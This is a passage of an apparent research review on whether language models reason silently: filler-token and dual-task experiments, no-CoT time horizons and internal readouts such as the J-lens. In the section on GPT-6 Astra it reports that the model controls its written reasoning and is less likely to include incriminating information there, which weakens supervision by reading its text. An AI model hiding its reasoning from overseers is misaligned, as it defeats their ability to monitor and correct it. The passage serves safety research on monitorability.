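A model can also prepare more than one answer when the prompt doesn't make clear which task to do. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, wrote prompts that mixed solved examples of several tasks, 20 of each in random order, and ended with a new input. In one set, every example added two numbers, but some gave the sum in digits and others in English, French or Spanish. For "91 + 83", Llama-3 70B gave the four correct answers probabilities of 52, 13, 11 and 22 percent. Across four sets of tasks, Llama-3, GPT-3.5 and Qwen-1.5 72B typically gave noticeable probability to the answers of at least two tasks.

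A model can divide its probability between the answers to two tasks without having seen those tasks mixed in training. Xiong and colleagues trained a small network to return one character from a string of eight, and every example in a training prompt used the same position. When they gave it a prompt in which half the examples returned the second character and half the sixth, the network gave each answer a probability of about one half.

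They describe the behaviour with a formula, which they call an oversimplification:

P(output | prompt) ≈ Σ P(output | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt)

The sum includes every task the model might be facing. If the examples make two tasks equally likely and the model can do both, each task's correct answer gets a probability of one half. On this view, the mixture comes from uncertainty about which task to do.

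Still, the model has to work out the answers before it can spread its probability over them. In another test, the input was a two-digit number, and the six possible tasks were to repeat it, negate it, add one, subtract one, double it or square it. Xiong and colleagues counted how many of the six correct answers appeared among the model's six most likely outputs. Larger Qwen-1.5 models generally got more of them. Doubling and squaring are different operations, so one forward pass can apparently carry out several short computations on the same number. They also prove that a seven-layer transformer can perform any number of such tasks together if it is wide enough, with one attention head per layer for each task.

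This is good evidence of concurrency, but it is far from showing two completed lines of reasoning. Most of the tasks take a single step, and the sums in four languages can share one addition. The answers' probabilities also cannot add up to more than one, so a model cannot give both answers a high probability, although it should be able to do so for two separate problems.

After the model writes the first token, it also tends to continue with one task and drop the rest, which Xiong and colleagues call "generation collapse". If an answer takes several tokens, the model can therefore do part of the work after it has dropped the other tasks. For example, the French for 174 begins with "cent", as does the French for every number from 100 to 199, so the first pass needs only a rough estimate of the sum to start a French answer.

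### Sums threaded through a sentence

Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, borrowed more directly from psychology. They alternated the words of a sentence with the parts of an addition problem, as in "The 5 cocktail + blended 6 the = bartender x5633", where the label at the end stands for the sum. The model then answered a question such as "Did the bartender blend the cocktail?" The correct answer is no, because in the sentence the cocktail blends the bartender, but a careless reader may say yes because bartenders normally blend cocktails. People rely more on plausibility when under mental load.

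The study compared three conditions: the sentence alone, the sentence with sums to ignore, and the sentence with sums to solve. In GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini, the gap in accuracy between plausible and implausible sentences tended to be widest when the model had to solve the sums, although o3-mini and o4-mini stayed close to 100 percent throughout. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3 and Gemma-3 generally did worse whenever sums interrupted the sentence, but having to solve the sums made no clear difference, so the interruption alone seems to explain most of their loss in accuracy.

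Emura and Sugawara conclude that the second task used up resources the three other models needed for grammar. This is hard to establish from their experiment because they told the models to write out every sum with its answer before answering the question. A model could therefore finish the arithmetic in text before turning to the sentence. o3-mini and o4-mini also produce a hidden chain of thought before they reply. So the study measures how well models handle two tasks in one request, without requiring them to do both silently or at the same time.

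The prompt also told the models to prioritize the sums over the question about the sentence, an instruction they did not get when they had to ignore the sums. This kind of instruction was enough to bring back the delay in Schumacher and colleagues' experiment, and the models may likewise have made more mistakes because of it. Errors were most common with 30-digit sums, which is consistent with a heavier load, but these sums also put many more digits between the words and more text before the answer.

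The study also has no condition in which the models solved the sums without the sentence, although it reports how often they solved them with it (GPT-4o got 99 percent of the simplest ones right). It scores comprehension only on trials where the model got the sum right. If a model kept up its comprehension by doing worse on the sums, the comparison would miss the drop in arithmetic accuracy.

The researchers gave the same task to 33 people, using only one-digit sums, and kept the 14 who passed the accuracy checks. Their mean accuracy on the comprehension questions was:

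| Sentence | Alone | With sums to ignore | With sums to solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 95% | 88% | 82% |
| Implausible | 92% | 84% | 75% |

The gap between the two kinds of sentence grew from 2.5 points to 6.4, and it also grew in the three models. Emura and Sugawara ran no statistical tests because there were so few people. Most of the drop in human accuracy was also common to both kinds of sentence, since accuracy fell by 13 points even on plausible ones. People saw the words one at a time and typed each sum as it came up, so they had to remember the beginning of the sentence while they calculated. The models had the whole sentence in the prompt and could attend to any word at any time. People and models may therefore make similar mistakes for quite different reasons.

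### Traces of a sum in 18 models

In *iLens*, Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues (2026) turned the painting case, in which the model silently computes 3² − 2, into a "Dual Task" and ran 50 samples of it on each of 18 open-weight models. They wanted to compare methods for reading internal states, so they scored whether certain words could be recovered from those states. They did not score whether the model knew the answer or whether it did worse on either task.

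Their method, iLens, takes the vector at one token position and layer and runs it through the rest of the network while blocking attention to all other positions. It then lists the words that the result favours. The table compares it with the J-lens, the readout that Anthropic's researchers used on Claude, and with Patchscopes, which inserts the vector into a different prompt and lets the model continue from there. The scores are averages over layers of how often a target word was among the ten most likely:

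| Model | iLens | J-lens | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 11.7% | 6.8% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 18.2% | 15.4% | 28.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28.6% | 26.9% | 24.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 30.4% | 17.7% | 13.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 16.1% | 10.6% | 31.3% |

Words connected with the silent sum therefore appear inside models from several families, including one with only 4 billion parameters, so the effect is not peculiar to Claude. The size of the effect is harder to judge because the methods rank the models differently. The largest of the three Qwen models shows the most under iLens and the J-lens but the least under Patchscopes. Patchscopes also scored almost exactly 62 percent on a separate arithmetic task in all three Qwen models, which suggests that its own prompt supplies some of the number words. With iLens, the later layers still process the vector, so they might complete a step of the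 sum that the model had not completed while writing.

Across all 18 models, iLens averaged 24.5 percent and the J-lens 16.8 percent, but those averages combine the Dual Task with four other tests that have only one task each, such as recovering a misspelled word.

The choice of target words further limits what the result shows. The words include "nine" and "seven", which the model has to work out, but also "calculation", "subtraction" and "equality", which it could get from reading the instruction. A model could therefore earn part of the score by representing that there is a calculation to do, without doing any of it.

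## Solving a second problem while writing unrelated text

Finding number words inside a model doesn't show that the model gets the silent sum right. A simpler test is to give the model a problem, put unrelated text between the problem and the answer, and compare the model's accuracy with and without that text. If accuracy is higher with the text, the model may have been working on the problem while processing the text.

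### Filler before the answer

The first tests of this kind mostly found no benefit. Models had to write filler, such as the alphabet or a count to 20, and then answer immediately. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 did no better with filler than without it, and GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 often lost count. GPT-4 gained about 10 percentage points on GSM8K, but it gained nothing on number sequences and showed no clear gain on addition or greatest common divisors. Filler should be especially useful for finding a greatest common divisor, because a model could try a different candidate at each position. One sceptic suggested that the strange text had disrupted habits GPT-4 learned in its training as an assistant. If so, the filler changed how the model answered without giving it more room to compute.

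Newer models gave clearer results. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) showed each model ten solved examples and told it to reply immediately with only a number. He added the word "Filler" and a count from 1 to 300 after the new problem. Where the developer allowed it, he also started the reply with "Answer:" so that the model only had to supply the number.

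On 907 mostly easy competition questions, such as how many ways police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs, Claude Opus 4.5 got 45.2 percent right without filler text and 51.0 percent with it. A difference that large would occur by chance less than one time in a million. On computer-generated arithmetic, counting to 100 raised the model's accuracy from 46.8 to 58.7 percent. Rows of dots and "lorem ipsum" worked about as well as counting.

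Greenblatt also tried repeating the problem instead of adding filler. These are some of the results on the competition questions:

| Model | Neither | Count to 300 | Five copies of the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4% | 46.1% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 31.6% | 32.7% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0% | 29.1% | 31.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.5% | 24.8% | 25.6% |
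| GPT-4 | 16.6% | 16.9% | 16.5% |

Neither filler nor repeats of the problem helped GPT-3.5, GPT-4o or GPT-5.1. Repeats generally helped weaker models more than filler did, and Claude Opus 3 was the first model to benefit measurably from them. Too much filler can lower accuracy. Opus 4.5 fell back to 55.5 percent on arithmetic when the count was extended to 1,000, and Brauer and colleagues also found that gains grew with the length of the filler, levelled off and then shrank. In Gemini 3 Pro, a count to 100 cut arithmetic accuracy from 53.2 to 31.8 percent, although ten copies of the problem raised it to 68.3 percent.

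It is a little surprising that the arithmetic problems benefit at all. A typical one is

(77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68))

where // means dividing and rounding down. Five of the six operations have to happen in order, starting with −35 × 23 and working outwards. Only 77 − −56 can happen alongside them. Since filler adds no steps in sequence, it should contribute little. However, each operation contains smaller steps, and a model could work out several of the digit products in −35 × 23 at the same time. It might also do the same calculation at several positions, so that errors partly cancel. Greenblatt didn't test these possibilities and notes that the gains on competition questions could come entirely from their arithmetic.

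### Writing a phrase 240 times

In Greenblatt's experiments, models only read the filler, but a 2026 study had models write it. The system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, contained an arithmetic problem and told the model to answer it at the end. The user then asked the model to write "the quick brown fox" up to 240 times, on numbered lines. Writing the lines was the main task, and the arithmetic was the silent one. The researchers used 100 problems at each length from one to ten operations and looked for the length at which a model got half of them right.

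Claude Opus 4.5 reached that point at about five operations after writing one line and about six after writing 240. Claude Sonnet 4 improved modestly, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-4.1 showed no clear change. Writing "i really like math" instead of the fox phrase made no real difference. When the researchers supplied up to 10,240 lines instead of having the model write them, the gain for Opus 4.5 levelled off at about 0.8 operations after roughly 10,000 tokens.

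Opus 4.5 could already solve half of the five-operation problems after writing a single line, so it might have solved a problem it got right after 240 lines without the extra lines. Only the gain in accuracy from writing more lines is evidence that the model worked silently on the problems during the main task.

Another version replaced the repeated phrase with prose. A model writing its own prose could encode partial results in its choice of words. A transformer processes text the same way whether it wrote or received it, so comparing the model's own prose with supplied prose isolates the effect of choosing the words. Opus 4.5 did about equally well with both, so it probably wasn't storing useful results in its wording. It did worst after writing vague sentences about solving problems, with no specific numbers or operations, even though this text looked the most like reasoning.

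The study can't show whether the silent task made the main task worse, because the researchers discarded replies that broke the required format, and the main task was repeating a phrase, which takes no reasoning. Opus 4.5 therefore managed the extra 0.8 operations when the main task required almost nothing.

### Thirteen models and a selection effect

Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 models on nested arithmetic like Greenblatt's and on multiplying two four-digit numbers. They used the same 1,000 problems of each type throughout, with ten solved examples in the prompt. The filler was a count from 1 to 100. Six of the models scored as follows:

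| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% | 40.2% | 61.0% | 65.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% | 14.1% | 77.0% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% | 69.2% |

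None of the seven open-weight models clearly gained from filler on nested arithmetic, but four of them gained on multiplication. If filler gives a model more room for parallel work, that would explain the difference. Multiplying two four-digit numbers involves 16 single-digit products that can be computed independently, whereas most steps in nested arithmetic depend on earlier ones. Low ability could also explain the difference, because several of the models scored very low on arithmetic, and filler seems to help only when a model already has some ability at the task.

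The largest gain in the study is probably misleading. With filler, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 61.7 to 91.7 percent on arithmetic. When asked to write the count itself, the model also wrote out its working in about 90 percent of replies, against instructions. The researchers scored only the remaining replies. If a model tends to write out its working when a problem is hard, those replies are mostly to easier problems, and the score goes up even if filler doesn't help.

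Results for Opus 4.5 show roughly how large this effect is. The model wrote out its working in 61 percent of replies and got 67.4 percent of the others right. When the researchers began its answer for it, the working almost disappeared and accuracy was 57 to 58 percent. Nobody outside Anthropic can begin a reply for Opus 4.6, so there is no corrected figure for that model. Results for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 have the same weakness. The study with the repeated phrase also discarded replies containing visible working, so selection may have affected its results.

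Baherwani and colleagues also compared 17 kinds of filler, including animal names, Fibonacci numbers and random tokens. Nearly all of them helped Opus 4.5 to some degree, and none hurt it. The effects on Qwen3-235B were much less consistent. When its prompt contained no solved examples, random numbers and the digits of pi made its multiplication worse, but with five or ten examples they were among the most helpful kinds. In the newer Qwen3.5-397B, animal names cut multiplication accuracy from 90.6 percent to almost zero, because the model wrote long replies instead of using the short answer format. Filler can evidently change the kind of reply a model gives, besides any effect on its calculations.

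### A hidden condition on the answer

Another experiment by the same researchers comes closer to a second task. The system prompt told the model to multiply two numbers for the user, but to reply "N/A" whenever the product met a certain condition. The model had to settle whether the condition applied before writing the first token of its reply. These are the percentages of qualifying problems on which it correctly wrote "N/A":

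| Condition on the product | Opus 4.5, no filler | Opus 4.5, filler | Qwen3-235B, no filler | Qwen3-235B, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is odd | 33.5% | 44.5% | 0% | 98.8% |
| Dividing it by 3 leaves 2 | 8.7% | 10.0% | 0% | 39.0% |
| Dividing four times it by 7 leaves 5 | 0.3% | 1.2% | 0% | 0% |

Opus 4.5 improved on odd products while still multiplying as accurately, on the problems that called for a product, as it had without any hidden condition. This is the best evidence from filler experiments that a model can do something extra without doing worse on its main task.

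The extra task takes only about one step, though. A product is odd exactly when both numbers are odd, so the model can tell that 4,217 × 3,859 is odd from the last digits, 7 and 9. On the harder conditions, the gains for Opus 4.5 were too small to distinguish from chance. The two tasks also aren't independent, because they use the same two numbers and the result of one determines whether the model reports the other.

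Without filler, Opus 4.5 caught only a third of the odd products, which is surprising for such an easy check. It can surely tell odd digits from even ones, so perhaps it often failed to apply the instruction, and filler made it more likely to apply it.

That explanation is even more plausible for Qwen3-235B, which never wrote "N/A" without filler but did so for 98.8 percent of odd products with it. A little extra computation is unlikely to produce such a large jump. Its multiplication accuracy on the remaining problems also fell, from 69.4 to 52.1 percent. Baherwani and colleagues think the model adopted a shortcut for the hidden condition at the expense of multiplication. Some of the fall could also come from false alarms, if a wrong "N/A" was counted as a wrong product. Either way, the result doesn't cleanly measure competition between two computations for the same resources.

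### Extra computation, a cue or a shift in attention

There are three main explanations for why filler helps. The model may use the extra positions to work on the problem. The filler may act as a cue, for instance that the question is hard and deserves care. Or the added tokens may shift the model's attention in a way that happens to improve its answers, even though the model does no work on the problem at those positions.

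To test the cue explanation, Greenblatt told Opus 4.5 to expect filler and then left it out. The model scored 45.8 percent on the competition questions, about the same as with neither filler nor any mention of it. It scored 50.4 percent with unannounced filler and 51.1 percent when the prompt called the filler numbers "distractor tokens", so the announcement doesn't explain the improvement.

If the filler helped only as a cue, it should also help when placed before the question. Baherwani and colleagues tested this by repeating the word "pause" many times. On multiplication, Opus 4.5 scored 71.8 percent without filler, 73.4 percent with filler before the question and 80.7 percent with filler after it. A transformer's attention reaches only backwards, so computation at positions before the question can't draw on it. The larger gain from filler after the question is good evidence that Opus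 4.5 uses those positions to compute something about the problem. When it wrote the pauses itself, it scored 82.0 percent, so producing the filler did not appear to lower its accuracy.

The comparison does not fully rule out the attention explanation, since filler after the question also moves the answer further from the question. The masking experiment on Qwen3-235B, which cut the filler positions off from the question, shows that this kind of effect can be enough to raise accuracy. On multiplication without solved examples, counting raised accuracy from 57.3 percent to 60.9 percent without the mask and to 60.7 percent with it. Baherwani and colleagues also cite Shi and colleagues, who produced similar gains without filler by directly adjusting a network's internal activity.

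The masking result comes from one model in one setting, and that model gains little from counting in most other settings. Brauer and colleagues could change DeepSeek V3's answer by transplanting stored filler entries from another question, so in that model the entries do contain information about the problem. The mechanism probably differs between models. Extra computation best explains the gain in Opus 4.5, while at least some of the gain in Qwen3-235B seems to come from shifts in attention or position.

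### When the other text is itself reasoning

Counting and repeating a phrase are too easy to represent a demanding main task. Baherwani and colleagues used a more demanding one, training Qwen3-235B on prompts with two GSM8K questions. The model wrote out its reasoning on the first question, then on the second, and gave both answers. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for getting the second answer right. Some versions also penalised visible work on the second question in the reasoning on the first, or favoured short reasoning on the second. A model could have earned a high reward by working on the second question while it wrote about the first.

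The model didn't work on the second problem while writing the first piece of reasoning in any version. The researchers checked this by deleting the first piece or replacing it with random tokens, and found that the second answer didn't depend on what the first piece contained. Deleting text also deletes whatever the model stored in its cache while writing it, so the check would detect silent work as well as results encoded in the wording.

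This is the only experiment here in which the main task is a real chain of reasoning, so the negative result matters. But it is stronger evidence about what this training encouraged than about what the model could do. The model raised its reward in other ways, and it had little to gain from starting on the second question early because the questions were easy for it. In one version, it still got 94 percent of the second questions right after the researchers removed its reasoning on the first.

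Training didn't make filler more useful either. After reinforcement learning on multiplication, Qwen3-235B scored 73.6 percent with filler and 73.2 percent without, well within chance. Training it to imitate Opus 4.5's filler replies also failed, which makes sense because the tokens in those replies contain none of the computation that made them useful. A different kind of training may do better. *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuned transformers manage only a few silent reasoning steps, but at least five times as many when training includes an auxiliary loss, an extra term in the quantity that training minimises. That result is for silent reasoning on a single task, without a second one alongside it.

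The reasoning a model writes about a problem could in principle be only filler, giving the model room to compute the answer without using what the text says. Sullivan and Koller (2026) tested this in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, using models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters that they had trained on GSM8K. They replaced the reasoning before a model's answer with reasoning of similar length from a different problem, then measured how likely the original answer still was. If the reasoning were only filler, the swap should make little difference. The probability of the original answer fell in every comparison, by 0.05 for one Gemma model and up to 0.92 for one Qwen model.

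Sullivan and Koller conclude that their models weren't reasoning invisibly. The swap shows that the content of the reasoning mattered, but a model that did some of its work invisibly could still fail the test. Unlike neutral filler, reasoning about another problem leads towards a wrong answer, which the model may adopt. The models were also far smaller than any known to benefit from filler without special training.

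### Longer silent chains in GPT-6 Astra

The models in these experiments are mostly from 2025 and early 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do much more than they can without writing out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested it in September 2026 on 37 benchmarks with no chain of thought ("no-CoT"). On 897 competition problems, apparently almost the same set as Greenblatt's, Astra got 77 percent right and GPT-5.5 got 39 percent. Astra also answered every question in a test that required up to ten successive lookups.

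Filler helped Astra more than it had helped Opus 4.5. Counting to 500 raised Astra's score on the competition problems by 12.4 points, more than half of the 22.9 percent it had been getting wrong. Opus 4.5 gained about a tenth of the problems it had missed. Results on other tasks were mixed. Astra gained about 4 points on a very hard task involving hash functions, which scramble data by a fixed procedure, but lost 14 points on strategic questions with numerical answers after counting only to ten.

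Researchers summarize such results as a time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when the model succeeds at it half the time. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put GPT-5.5's horizon without written reasoning at about 3 minutes and projected about 7 minutes by 2028. Astra's horizon is probably between 15 and 40 minutes. This estimate is rough because Astra solved almost everything in ten of the benchmarks, leaving too few long tasks to show where it fails. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks of longer tasks and assumed Astra would score zero on them. Without these, their short-answer benchmarks gave 2.5 hours.

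An informal comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, gives a better sense of how many dependent steps Astra can take. The final steps were always the same. Starting from a capital city, the model had to identify the inventor after whom its airport is named, count the letters in the surname and name the element with that atomic number. Each version of the question started one step or so further back:

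| Starting point | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same capital, via the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same capital, via Albert Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

Each percentage comes from only 20 to 50 attempts, but the difference between the models is large. The decline down the table suggests that Astra follows the chain, because if it had memorised the result, it could answer equally well from every starting point.

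A change in architecture may be part of the reason. Fortune (2026) covered reports that Astra uses recurrent depth, in which a network runs some of its layers more than once before producing a token. OpenAI researchers responded that the company had limited its use of the method. Even modest looping could help a model combine stored facts, because an intermediate result computed too late for the layers holding the next fact can be used when those layers run again.

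In each of these tests, Astra had only one problem to solve and wrote either nothing or a count before its answer. The results show that it can silently work through a longer chain of reasoning than earlier models could, but not whether it can do this while writing an argument about something else. That question has become more pressing for anyone who supervises the model by reading its text, because OpenAI reports in its safety overview that Astra can control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol could and is less likely to include incriminating information there.

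## Reading a silent task from a model's internal activity

Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for a silent task directly by recording the residual stream while the model writes about something else. They can also alter what they find there and see whether the model's answer changes.

### Thinking about aquariums while copying a sentence

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) told Claude models to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In a second condition, he told them not to think about the word.

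To detect "aquariums" inside the network, Lindsey built a concept vector by recording the model's internal state just before it answered "Tell me about aquariums" and subtracting the average state for 100 other words. The subtraction removes whatever all such requests have in common. At each token of the copied sentence, he then measured the cosine similarity between the residual stream and this vector, which is higher the more closely the two point in the same direction.

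Every model represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. In Claude Opus 4.1, the similarity jumped at certain tokens, with no obvious pattern. The gap typically emerged in the second half of the layers. Most models also represented the word slightly above baseline when told not to think about it. Offering a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as a direct instruction. By contrast, "There is such thing as aquariums" and "There is no such thing as aquariums" produced little or no gap, so negative wording alone doesn't explain the result.

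The models differed in the last few layers, which choose the next token. In Opus 4 and 4.1, the representation of the unrelated word faded to baseline by the final layer. In the Claude 3 models it remained in the final layer, which Lindsey interprets as an impulse to say the word. Only a representation that fades is clearly silent, since anything left in the final layer could affect the text. The fading may also occur because newer models are more certain of the next token, so its representation overwhelms all others.

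### Replications in open models

Researchers repeated the experiment on 14 open-weight models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tulu 3 families, with between 0.3 and 235 billion parameters. Every model represented the word above baseline when told to think about it. The gap showed no clear trend with model size, although each family had only a few models. Fading was clearest in the two largest Qwen models. It also depended on the word, since in Qwen3-14B "mirrors" faded before the output and "denim" did not. The timing of the fading was reliably related to confidence in the next token in only two models, which gives little support to the idea that this confidence causes the fading.

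Another replication used Gemma 3 27B and added a condition in which the prompt never mentioned the word. Cosine similarity showed only a small effect, so the researcher also used a trained decoder that turns an internal state into a written description. A second language model scored from 0 to 100 how clearly each description referred to the word:

| Instruction | Average over tokens | Average of the highest token in each reply |
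|---|---|---|
| Think about the word | 54.4 | 91.4 |
| Don't think about it | 1.2 | 10.3 |
| Word never mentioned | 0.04 | 0.2 |

Gemma often failed to keep the word out of its text. When told to think about a word, it changed the sentence in 712 of 2,500 replies, usually by adding the word. It changed the sentence in only four replies when told not to think about the word, and each of those sentences already contained it. For example, "Fresh bread was baking in the oven" became "Warm material was progressing within the heated compartment". The researcher excluded the altered replies from the measurements. The 14-model study supplied the sentence instead of letting the models write it, so they could not change it.

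In Gemma, the signal for the unrelated word was also strongest where that word could plausibly come next, such as after "the" in "They watched the sunset". The researcher may therefore have partly measured a candidate for the next word, which would be less like a separate thought.

### What the J-lens measures

A researcher has to build a concept vector for each word in advance. The J-lens, or Jacobian lens, covers every token in the vocabulary at once. It estimates which words become more likely, now or later in the text, when an internal state changes slightly. For each layer ℓ, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines a matrix

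*J*(ℓ) = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*)

Here *h*(ℓ, *t*) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position *t*, and *h*(final, *t*′) is the residual stream in the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The fraction stands for a table showing how much each number in the second vector changes when each number in the first changes slightly. Averaging over many positions in 1,000 texts removes effects peculiar to one text and leaves the state's general tendency. The readout for a state *h* at that layer is then

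softmax(*W* × norm(*J*(ℓ) × *h*))

Multiplying by *J*(ℓ) translates the state into the form used in the last layer, and "norm" rescales it. The matrix *W*, which the model normally uses to choose its next token, gives every token a score, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one. Researchers read the few highest-scoring tokens. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out *J*(ℓ) and treats a middle layer as if it were the last one. It works well in late layers but less well in earlier ones.

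Because the average includes later positions, the J-lens can list words that the model isn't about to write. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied the sentence about the painting while concentrating on citrus fruits, "orange" ranked first at "ook" over a range of layers. Words such as "fruit", "imagine" and "thinking" led in the intermediate layers, and "edly", the next token, led in the last ones. Some of Gemma's words may have been candidates for the next word, but "orange" can't have been, because no fruit could follow "crook". In the version with 3² − 2, "arithmetic", "nine" and "seven" appeared at successively later layers, before "edly" again took the lead.

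The researchers ran many such trials and counted a success if the target ranked first at even one layer and token of the copied sentence. This almost never happened without an instruction, but it happened in a substantial share of trials with one, and that share tended to rise with the size of the Claude model. The standard is generous and doesn't show how consistently the model represented the target.

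A third task had the model silently count the characters in each line of a passage. At the end of a 40-character line, "forty" appeared in the J-lens, along with near misses such as 39 and 41. Because the model was reading the passage rather than copying it, no main task competed with the counting. In Opus 4.5, the share of top-ranked numbers that matched the true count ranged from 14 to 56 percent, depending on how the instruction was worded.

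The two methods largely measure different things, which may explain why the rise with model size seems to conflict with the 14-model replication. Typically only 6 to 7 percent of a concept vector's variance lies in the J-space, the states that a small number of J-lens words can describe, but that part matters most for what the model reports. When Claude had thought of an item from a category, replacing the J-space part of the item's concept vector put the substitute among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with only 5 percent when the rest of the vector was replaced. Cosine similarity with a concept vector may therefore mostly reflect content that has little effect on what the model could say.

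### A tag on the prompt or deliberate control

A simple mechanism could explain how a model follows an instruction to think about a word. While reading the prompt, the model might tag "aquariums" as worth attending to. Attention heads would then copy information from the tagged word to later positions, whatever the model was writing there. Models need something like this to write about a topic a user asks for, so the same mechanism could also work when they are told to think about one. Lindsey suggested this explanation, and the 14-model replication supports it, because an effect found in a model with 0.3 billion parameters is unlikely to require sophisticated control over the model's own thinking.

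The J-lens results also fit this explanation. For categories and sums, naming the target in the prompt with no instruction made it show up nearly as much as telling the model to concentrate on it. Telling the model not to think about the target had about the same effect, but calling it irrelevant to the task made it show up much less. A tag can account for all of this if telling the model not to think about a word draws attention to it and calling the word irrelevant draws attention away.

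Some evidence suggests a more deliberate kind of control. When researchers told Sonnet 4.5 not to think about one of 40 concepts, words beginning with "fail" appeared in the J-lens on 93 percent of trials and "damn" on 82 percent. Neither appeared when they told it to think about the concept. In the base model, before assistant training, the figures were 17 and 30 percent. The researchers tentatively suggest that the model notices its failure to suppress the thought. But it may only be reacting to the instruction, since nobody tested whether the words disappear when suppression succeeds.

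The instruction also doesn't seem to change how the model processes the text. When researchers told a model to imagine that some JavaScript code was written in Python, "python" rose sharply in the J-lens. But the model's representation of the programming language outside the J-space barely changed, although real Python code changed it a lot. The instruction seems to add a label alongside the model's ordinary reading of the code.

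A tag could even explain the silent arithmetic. Attention would bring "3² − 2" to the current position, and the layers would then compute the answer, much as they would if someone had asked for it. The model would still be calculating while it copied the sentence, but it might fetch the expression and start over at each token instead of building on earlier work. We can't tell these two possibilities apart using a calculation that fits in a single pass.

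### Changing an intermediate result

A word that appears in the J-lens may not affect the model's answer. To test this, Anthropic's researchers replaced one word's direction in the residual stream with another's and left everything else unchanged. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answered 8, and "spider" appeared in its middle layers. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the model answered 6.

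They repeated this on 50 questions with one unspoken step. The swap made the answer that matched the new intermediate word the model's top answer in 54 percent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate word worked earlier in the network than swapping the answer, by about 17 percent of the network's depth, so the model seems to use the intermediate word before it has the answer. This is evidence against the objection that the vector for "spider" might already contain some "8", so that the swap changes the answer directly, because in that case both swaps should work at the same depth.

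Opus 4.5 also solved (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in a single forward pass. The J-lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. Altering the state for 21 changed the answer only when done around 71 percent of the way through the network, and altering the state for 42 changed it only around 79 percent of the way through. The calculation took three dependent steps, one more than the silent sum, but the model had nothing else to write.

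None of the swap tests took place during copying:

| Silent content | What the model was doing | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Citrus fruits | Copying a sentence | Readout |
| 3² − 2 | Copying a sentence | Readout |
| Characters in a line | Reading a passage | Readout |
| An unspoken step, such as "spider" | Answering a question | Readout, and the answer changed after a swap |
| (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 | Answering a question | Readout, and the answer changed after alterations |

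The swap tests make it plausible that "nine" also leads to "seven" during copying, but the copying experiment doesn't establish this. The model never had to report the result of its silent sum, so "seven" could appear and then go unused.

### Results stored at a row of dots

Brauer and colleagues altered what models had stored while processing filler, which is text unrelated to the problem. In sums that required recalling one fact, transplanting the stored entries showed that they affect the answer. They also used equations such as ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, then asked for the value of 3da − 79. The model has to find that da is 81, a number that doesn't appear in the prompt, before it can answer 164.

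They took 409 pairs of such questions, with the same arithmetic but different middle values, and moved only the entries stored at 100 dots from one run to the other. The answer matching the transplanted middle value rose from about 236th to about 15th in DeepSeek V3's ranking. The model's answer changed in 35 percent of cases but became the expected one in only 6.4 percent, so most changes were damage from the transplant. But random damage would be unlikely to raise one particular answer by more than 200 places, so the dots must contain information about a value the model had worked out.

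Different intermediate results were also stored at different dots. In sums of two recalled facts, moving all the stored entries raised the other question's answer by 70 places. Moving only the entries at the 12 positions where the first fact was readable raised it by 65, while moving those at the other 41 raised it by 12. The second fact had its own positions, and moving the entries there had a similar effect. This is the clearest evidence that separate intermediate results can be stored at separate tokens of unrelated text, although both results belonged to one sum.

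In the equations, intermediate values appeared across the dots in the same order of layers as when the model answered without filler. The calculation looked more like one ordinary forward pass spread over more positions than like a written chain of thought. This agrees with the limit on serial depth.

Brauer and colleagues also tried to recover the values without knowing them in advance. They applied the logit lens at every dot in the second half of the layers and subtracted the average readout over many questions, which removes words that always appear. They then added up the scores and gave the 50 highest-scoring tokens to another language model, which acted as a judge and saw neither the question nor the answer. The table shows how often the right values were among the top two tokens, and how often they were among the judge's top two guesses:

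| Task | Model | Top two tokens | With a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recalled fact | DeepSeek V3 | 84.8% | 94.3% |
| Two recalled facts | DeepSeek V3 | 35.2% | 82.3% |
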